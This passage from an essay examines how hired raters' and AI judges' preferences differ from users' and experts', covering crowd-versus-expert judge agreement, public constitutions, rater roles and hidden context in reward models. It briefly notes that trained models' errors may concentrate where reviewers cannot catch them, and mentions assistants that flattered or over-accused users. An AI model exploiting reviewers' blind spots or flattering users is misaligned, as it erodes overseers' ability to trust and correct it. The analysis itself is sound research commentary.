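| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 | 4.3 | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 | 2.2 | 23.7% |

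All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. The 95% intervals for these gaps exclude zero, but in the analysis of all comparisons, which Jha had planned to treat as the main one, two of the three intervals touch zero. An earlier run of the second judge, with half as many comparisons, also showed no clear gap. The direction is consistent, but the effect is small and may be smaller than the headline figures.

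The cause is unknown. Jha first thought that noisy judging hid part of the effect, so more reliable judges would show a larger gap. In the consistent comparisons, more reliable judges showed a smaller gap, and Jha withdrew the explanation. That pattern may not mean much, since the gap across all comparisons does not shrink steadily as judges become more reliable. Another possible cause is that the models' own preference training relied on crowdworkers, but Jha had no information about that training and could not test this.

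Ties could also contribute. If a split between MultiPref's two experts counts as a tie, and the experts split more often than the crowdworkers, a judge that seldom declares ties will agree with the experts less often even if it shares their standards. Repeating the test only where both pools were unanimous would help rule this out.

Presentation strongly affected the judges' verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers reversed between about a quarter and nearly half of them. In another test, Jha kept the model and the prompt the same but asked for the verdict as a single digit instead of inside a short structured record. The judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons. Of the reversals, 146 went from A to B and 3 from B to A, so the change in format introduced a strong preference for the second answer. These rates can't be compared directly with the gap between pools, because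 they measure changes in individual verdicts and the gap is a difference in average agreement. A developer that used only one order and one format could easily mistake their effects for the judge's assessment of the answers.

A claim that a judge "agrees with humans 54% of the time" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out which humans. The first Qwen model's figure is 54% against crowdworkers and 47% against experts. The gap could be much larger on the DICES conversations, where a judge that always matched the crowd's majority would score 100% against the crowd but only 66% against Google's safety experts. A developer that wants to know whether its judge applies its policy would learn little from the judge's agreement with the crowd.

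### Rules from a thousand Americans

If the rules determine much of what a model learns, the public could have a say by writing them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and the survey company could not balance it by race.

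Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and required people to vote on at least 30, or on all those available, before adding their own. After removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals they considered unsuitable, the researchers had 275 statements.

An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share that agreed in one group by the share that agreed in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and narrowly misses the cutoff of 0.723. One with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller scores 0.38 and also fails, even though about three-quarters of all participants would support it.

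*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. This scoring method protects a large minority more than a simple vote would, but only if the algorithm identifies that minority as a group. People outnumbered within both groups can still lose every vote.

Participants mostly agreed. The median polarization score was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. But people can easily agree that a chatbot should be unbiased and still disagree about which answer is biased. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this, and that they had not asked how to choose when two principles conflict.

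Roughly half of the ideas in the final text overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The final text emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Staff still had considerable influence. They set the cutoff so that the public's text would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's, merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between answers.

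The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the human comparisons for helpfulness. Both models therefore still learned what was helpful from hired raters' choices. The two models performed about equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

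Crowdworkers noticed little difference between the models. The largest gap was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. This gap was in the harm scores, but it is unclear which model did better because a higher score means less harmful in the paper's text and more harmful in its table.

On the American poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues used, the model trained on the public's rules matched every political group 2 to 3 points less closely than the other model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because of the emphasis on impartiality. But when they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence and the other declined to answer. The public had asked for an objective model, which need not share the public's opinions.

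### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge specific answers rather than write rules. In August 2025 it published results from about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English but could explain their choices in their own language. An earlier pilot of similar size had contributed to the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

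Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored the answers against ready-made rubrics and wrote their own rubric items. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rules.

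The participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. As with raters and researchers, some of the remaining 20% may be noise rather than disagreement with the rules. The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and OpenAI warned that another model's interpretation might differ.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A principle like "be objective" is least likely to settle what people want on these subjects.

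OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

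OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, considering safety policy, products in development and risks that participants had not been asked about. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the survey led to new guidance on political content. It also reports that OpenAI did not adopt a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred one to allow erotica for consenting adults.

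There was reason for caution because participants had judged each answer on its own, and someone who sees nothing wrong with one tailored political message may object to a system that can send millions. But OpenAI did not ask them about such trade-offs or show them the final proposals to check that it had understood what they wanted.

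## What the gap means for "actual approval" as a training target

If Hugh rated carelessly in Christiano's proposal, he would notice the results and could correct his ratings. A contractor who overrates a confident answer about ibuprofen never sees a patient act on it, and the patient can't change the contractor's rating. Preference training therefore lacks one of the safeguards that made approval look like a safe target. It may also train on the wrong people's approval, as a short argument suggests:

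1. Preference training produces answers that the people who supply the choices approve of.
2. Hired raters, or language models standing in for them, supply most of the choices.
3. What they approve of differs systematically from what the principals approve of.
4. Success at this training is therefore not the same as success at winning the principals' approval.

A model trained on raters' choices will often please users too, because raters and users often prefer the same answer. The argument is only that raters' approval doesn't guarantee anyone else's, so a popular assistant doesn't refute it.

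### How well the premises hold

The claim that training produces what raters approve of is too strong, because training hard on a reward model's scores can produce answers that raters would dislike. Ghafouri and colleagues add that RLHF assumes raters have a preference to begin with and that the task captures it. They consider this reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many choices between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. But when a rater has no preference between two greetings, there is no approval for training to learn.

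*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studied how raters weigh principles such as helpfulness and avoiding harm when these conflict. Reward models fine-tuned on raters' choices weighed the principles in much the same way, but the paper concluded that RLHF may not be enough to pass those priorities on to the language model later in the process. It tested this by asking language models to pick the better of two answers. A model might pick badly and still write the kind of answer that raters like, so the result is only indirect evidence about what the models write.

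Even if a model doesn't learn to aim for its raters' approval, that is no reason to think it aims for users' approval instead. The argument depends only on the weaker premise that training pushes a model toward whatever raters' choices reward.

Meta and OpenAI have trained on users' own reactions as well as hired raters' choices. Those reactions do express a principal's approval, but they didn't reveal the problem with the GPT-4o update. For the assistants on sale in 2026, outsiders can't calculate what share of the choices comes from raters, users or AI judges.

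The argument depends mostly on the claim that raters and principals differ systematically, which is true of some rater pools and subjects but not of others. OpenAI's closely supervised raters did not differ measurably from its researchers in judging summaries, but Google's safety experts seem to have applied a stricter standard than the crowd raters did. The conclusion therefore has to be drawn separately for each subject, and it matters most where raters and principals favor opposite answers.

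### Extension, evidence and authority

A disagreement between a rater and a developer is a fault only if the rater was supposed to choose as the developer would. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rating can have. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. In the second, raters supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers, so designers who disagree with a rating have a reason to reconsider their own view.

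In the third role, authority, a rating gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has any such authority. A group of raters could acquire it if a random or representative process selected them from the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

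The roles have different implications for how a developer should run the work.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Usually by majority, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the answer is true, given what they know | Measure agreement among raters | Often by majority |
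| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the answer offensive | Avoid both of the checks above | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Whether the system should be able to give this answer | Avoid both of the checks above | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

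Agreement among raters is a poor test of whether they represent the public, because the public may be divided. If a community splits 60 to 40 over a joke, two raters drawn from it at random will agree only 52% of the time. A developer that dismissed raters for disagreeing would discard the information about public opinion that it had paid them to provide.

Using raters to extend a developer's judgment conflicts directly with treating them as an authority. To extend its own judgment, a developer selects raters who agree with its researchers, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they disagree. Each step reduces the independence that would give the raters authority. The Peking University team required its raters to match its own answers, so it could not also have presented their safety labels as the public's view.

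Coyne thinks extension usually conflicts with evidence as well, since raters cannot aim at two standards at once. The exception is when the developer's own aim is to follow the facts or a community's standards, in which case it should hire people who know the facts or the community, even if they disagree with its staff. Evidence and authority combine more easily. In a comparison Coyne takes from the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the right answer and because the jurors were picked at random.

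Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, mainly because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. OpenAI's earlier summarization projects also count as extension. Anthropic's 2022 assistant counts as evidence, since the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. A DeepMind project from the same year, in which raters judged whether answers had broken specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice, also counts as evidence.

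Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic kept its raters strictly to one role. OpenAI asked candidates for which groups they could recognize offensive speech, which matters more if raters are to supply evidence. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters in a Slack channel, which mixed its own judgment with theirs. "Evidence" also describes Anthropic's intentions better than its pool of raters. Evidence about users' preferences would have required a representative sample, and evidence about facts would have required expertise, but Anthropic chose people mainly for the quality of their conversations.

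Raters may not know which role they have. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, which doesn't settle whether they should apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. If raters differ in which they apply, the reward model learns from a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne suspects this partly explains why raters often agree so little.

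A developer can also describe its raters' role misleadingly, by presenting them as independent experts or public representatives while controlling their answers. It then appears to share responsibility for the model's behavior, though it has kept most of the control.

The meaning of "actual approval" also depends on the rater's role. A rater who extends the designers' judgment may dislike an answer and still correctly mark it as better, because the task is to predict what the designers would approve of. A rater who supplies evidence reports a belief, perhaps about other people's tastes. Only raters with authority, or users judging for themselves, give approval as Hugh did.

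### A drug dose, a tone of voice and a disputed election

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role according to the kind of question. Whether a dose of medicine is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so raters should supply evidence. Coyne adds that designers know no more about dosage than raters do. That is a reason for designers not to overrule raters, but it doesn't make the raters trustworthy. A general pool of raters may know as little as the designers, and then the evidence has to come from pharmacists. A difference between rater and user is welcome here, because a user who likes a wrong dose when the answer sounds reassuring is better served by a pharmacist who marks it down.

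Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer. Coyne favors extension because the company owns the product and has an interest in how it addresses people, but raters may also know something about customers' tastes. The user who reads the answer has some claim to a say in its tone too. A developer can often satisfy that claim by letting users ask for another tone, without first finding out which one most people prefer.

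Coyne's political example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne assigns this decision to authority. There is a fact about who won, but withholding it from millions of people raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so the public should have a binding say.

The example raises two questions that need different judges. A representative panel could decide whether an assistant should discuss disputed elections, but not who won, which is a matter of fact. It is also unclear which public the panel should represent. A panel of Americans would represent the voters in that election, but the assistant also answers people in many other countries.

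By Coyne's standard, OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec gave participants no authority. Their answers served as evidence, and OpenAI's staff could reject the changes those answers suggested. Anthropic's experiment with a constitution written by the public came closer to giving participants authority, because the researchers trained a model on that constitution, though they edited it first.

Coyne concludes that developers should split ratings into separate qualities and collect each in the way that suits it. For the ibuprofen answer, pharmacists would judge accuracy and people who know the company's style would judge tone. Training usually needs a single score, so someone must then decide how to weigh accuracy against tone. Coyne leaves this open, but points out that an ordinary overall rating also includes such a trade-off implicitly.

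### Why more ratings don't cancel a shared difference

The objection that raters' mistakes and odd tastes cancel out over hundreds of thousands of choices is correct for noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If the random part of people's judgments has the same distribution for every answer and is independent across answers, then under mild conditions and with enough data, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to people.

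A difference between rater groups that favors one kind of answer does not cancel out when their ratings are pooled. Suppose 70% of crowd raters and 20% of experts prefer the confident answer A, and let c be the crowd's share of the ratings. The share of all ratings that favor A is 0.7c + 0.2(1 − c), which exceeds 50% when c exceeds 60%.

| Crowd's share of the ratings | Ratings that favor A | Tuned model's preference with beta at 0.1 |
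|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | B by about 7 to 1 |
| 60% | 50% | Neither |
| 80% | 60% | A by about 58 to 1 |
| 100% | 70% | A by about 4,800 to 1 |

Collecting a hundred times as many ratings in the same proportions would leave every row unchanged. The model's answer depends on the mix of ratings, so it can reverse without anyone in either group changing their mind. Budgets can easily push the crowd's share past 60%. If an expert's rating costs ten times as much as a crowd rating and the developer spends the same amount on each group, the crowd supplies 91% of the ratings.

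Majority voting wouldn't help, because it amplifies a preference that most raters share. The developer could give experts' ratings more weight, but only if it recorded who gave each rating. A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answers but no information about the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affected the choice but doesn't reach the reward model, including the rater's identity and instructions.

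Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its users' choices. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less often, which slightly improves the advice for most users but badly harms the students who need the grant.

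More comparisons can't solve this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, and the other 20%, who are low-income, gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant is then worth 3.2 points on average. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, mentioning it would instead lose 0.4 points on average. In both cases, 80% of students would choose against mentioning it and 20% in favor, so a reward model trained on those choices can't distinguish the two cases, however many students it learns from. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone when some of the context is hidden.

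Average value isn't always the right target either. A method that gives full weight to strong feelings can let a small group with extreme preferences decide for everyone, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also consider dangerous.

With more than two answers, the most popular one may not win. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard reward models rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Add to the ibuprofen example an answer C that refuses to discuss medicine. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest score. If C had not been among the options, A would have won. (The result assumes that people compare every pair equally often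 and that the reward model can give any answer any score.)

This rule can also reward people for misstating their preferences. If the 60% who like A pretend to prefer the refusal to the hedged answer, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Hired raters who don't know how a developer will use their choices have little reason to try this, but members of the public might have more reason to if they know their votes will decide how a model treats a political subject.

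Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden instructions on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harm. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harm choices and one on both. On pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, the helpfulness model scored the unsafe answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which ordinary answers raters found more helpful.

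As a partial remedy, the researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This favors answers that look acceptable under either instruction. In one version, it reduced the preference for unsafe answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. The researchers did not train an assistant with these reward models, so the figures describe only how the reward models score answers.

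### Unanimous and split choices look alike

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that standard reward models don't give contested answers nearly equal scores. If they did, training would push the assistant less strongly on the subjects that divide people. The study used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness. It counted a pair as split if raters preferred different answers, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were split.

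When raters split over a pair of answers, reward models scored the two answers about as far apart as they did when raters agreed. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap in scores could identify the pairs with the strongest splits. For reward models trained on MultiPref's majority choices, a pair with a strong split had a smaller gap than a pair without one only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

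A reward model trained on every choice should in theory learn a gap of zero for a pair that divides raters evenly, but each pair gets only a few ratings, and the model has to recognize from the text alone that an answer will divide people. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a range of opinion did better, at 58% to 65%, and the best of them predicted individual choices about as accurately as standard ones. An AI judge would not have revealed the splits either, since on MultiPref it picked a winner in 74% of split pairs and 73% of the pairs where raters agreed.

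The researchers attribute most of the splits among raters to individual taste rather than mistakes. They linked 38% of the MultiPref splits they examined to a difference in how wordy the answers were, and 14% to errors in an answer. But they inferred these causes by reading the answers, and two long answers nearly always differ in length or layout. They didn't ask the raters to explain or repeat their choices, so they couldn't tell how many splits came from inconsistency. The splits show that a developer who looks only at a reward model's scores can miss a disagreement among raters, but they don't show that raters and principals differ.

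### The developer's approval of the finished model

Developers could reply that raters' choices are only one input to training. The company tests the finished model and decides to release it, so the model has the company's approval whatever its raters thought.

Testing corrects some mismatches, as it did when Anthropic's assistant became too accusatory. But a company can read only a tiny fraction of what a model will write. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous error about a drug, reviewers who read 1,000 answers have a 90% chance of missing the error. Over 100 million answers, the model would make it about 10,000 times.

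The errors that remain may also be unusually hard to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents are trained to produce work that people review, their mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about agents that do safety research, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary answers. Suppose a model begins with 50 kinds of error that raters notice and 50 that they don't. If training removes 45 of the noticeable kinds and none of the others, the model has improved, but raters miss 91% of the kinds that remain. Developers who miss the same errors as their raters will find little wrong with the model.

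A release decision also expresses approval of a whole model compared with the alternatives, such as keeping the previous version for another month. A company can approve of a release without approving of how the model handles questions about ibuprofen. And the company is only one principal, so its approval can't stand in for that of the customers and users who will rely on the answers.

### When the guideline decides

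Raters' tastes hardly matter when the developer's guideline settles a comparison, because the raters are then applying the judgment of whoever wrote it. For example, if OpenAI's guideline is to reward humility, a rater who follows it by choosing a hedged answer is expressing the approval of the guideline's author. This brings the training closer to the developer's approval but no closer to the user's.

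However, guidelines leave many comparisons undecided. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a rater has to interpret the request, decide which principles apply and choose between them when they conflict. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One answer lists possible causes, including a brain tumor, another recommends seeing a doctor, and a third offers reassurance. A guideline to be accurate, refer users to experts and reduce anxiety supports all three, so the rater's own priorities determine the choice.

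Buyl and colleagues estimated how often principles conflict in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and in a safety dataset from Peking University. They took 21 principles from the experiment on a public constitution and had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each principle favored. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored opposite answers. In the rest, either all the principles that favored an answer favored the same one, or no principle favored either answer.

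When the principles agreed on an answer, raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the choices don't show that raters disobeyed instructions, because the raters had never seen the 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have applied some of the principles badly. Its own choices went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when the same model decides what the principles favor. That figure therefore isn't proof that an AI judge is more principled than people.

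Results on the same measure led Buyl and colleagues to doubt that RLHF passes on raters' priorities. Reward models fine-tuned on Anthropic's data went against the agreed principles 22% to 23% of the time, fairly close to the raters' rate, but a Llama model did so 66.1% of the time before RLHF and 67.3% after.

Developers could measure the guideline's influence more directly by giving one group of raters the full guideline and another only the request and the answers, then comparing their choices on the same pairs. Where the guideline reverses the majority's choice, the result reflects the preference of whoever wrote the guideline. If most raters in both groups prefer the same answer, they would probably have chosen it without the guideline.

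### What would close the gap

Giving the same rater more resources could remove some causes of the gap, but others would remain until someone else did the judging.

| Cause | In the ibuprofen example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The rater doesn't check the claim | More time for the same rater |
| Missing knowledge | The rater doesn't know which drugs interact | A pharmacist's note |
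| Missing context | The rater doesn't know what the user takes | The user's details |
| A wrong belief about the model | The rater expects the assistant to get drug advice wrong | Representative examples of its answers |
| A different reading of the criterion | The rater takes "helpful" to mean comforting | A clearer guideline |
| Different values | The rater worries less than the user about a small risk of serious harm | A judge who shares the user's values |
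| No standing to decide | The rater chooses a risk that someone else will bear | The user, or people who represent those affected |

Raters can disagree in the same way whether they read a question differently or hold different values, so it matters which is the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a model might adapt to different users if people want different things, but that developers should fix the question if people have understood it differently. Training separate versions of an assistant for raters who read "helpful" in two ways would preserve a misunderstanding.

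Researchers are developing ways to supply what raters lack. The UK's AI Security Institute describes giving judges an AI assistant or having them decide a debate between two strong models. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, describes similar work called amplified oversight, which aims to help people judge tasks that have become too hard to check unaided.

Helping raters doesn't remove every mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in methods of this kind. Whoever provides the help can also steer the result. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation when developers show raters examples of a system's behavior. The examples calibrate raters' beliefs if they are representative of how the system acts. A developer that showed only the assistant's best medical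 answers could get raters to reward confidence without telling them to.

A developer can test why raters and users disagree by giving raters the information they lack and measuring how much their choices change. Suppose 70% of raters and 40% of users prefer the confident answer. If the raters' figure falls to 50% once they know the user's medicines and have a pharmacist's note, the missing information explained 20 of the 30 points. The other 10 might reflect different values or a note that the raters didn't understand. If the note would change users' minds too, the developer has to give it to both groups before comparing them.

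A developer can check whether the help made raters more accurate about a dose, because a correct answer exists. Other questions don't allow this check. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a form of debate that can tolerate a limited share of human errors. In the discussion of the paper, a reader asked how anyone could measure that share when many of the questions have no known answers.

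### Why idealizing the rater isn't enough

If lack of time and information causes much of the gap, training on raters' idealized judgment instead of their actual approval would remove many mistakes, but the result would still be the raters' judgment.

Suppose a rater and a user both think that taking ibuprofen with certain tablets carries a 10% risk of kidney damage. Both count relief from the headache as worth 1 point. The rater counts kidney damage as a loss of 20 points, for an expected loss of 2, while the more cautious user counts it as 100, for an expected loss of 10. Both therefore prefer a hedged answer that recommends asking a pharmacist to a confident one. If both then learn that the true risk is 2%, the rater's expected loss falls to 0.4 and the user's to 2. The rater now prefers the confident answer, while the user still prefers the hedged one. Full information has corrected the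 mistake they shared but made them disagree about which answer is better.

The two might still converge if enough reflection led everyone to the same values, but the studies of raters and experts don't show that it would. Long reflection might also change their values in different directions.

*Human-AI Complementarity* claims that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on questions of human values, though one reader disputed that phrase. Even if this is true of people in general, it doesn't make one person accurate about another's values. A rater may know best how much they themselves fear kidney damage and still guess badly how much the user fears it.

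A developer could instead ask an idealized rater what the user would want. Such a rater, fully informed about the drug and the user's values, would answer correctly. Coyne allows this exception, in which one person aims to follow another's standard. But the target is then the user's judgment, and idealizing the rater only improves the prediction of it. Real raters would need to know something about the user, and the developer would need users' own considered judgments to check the raters' predictions.

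Even perfect prediction doesn't settle who is entitled to decide. A panel of experts might correctly predict how a representative group would vote on whether an assistant should discuss a disputed election. On Coyne's account, their prediction would be good evidence of the public's view, but a decision based on it would lack the authority of one made by the public's representatives.
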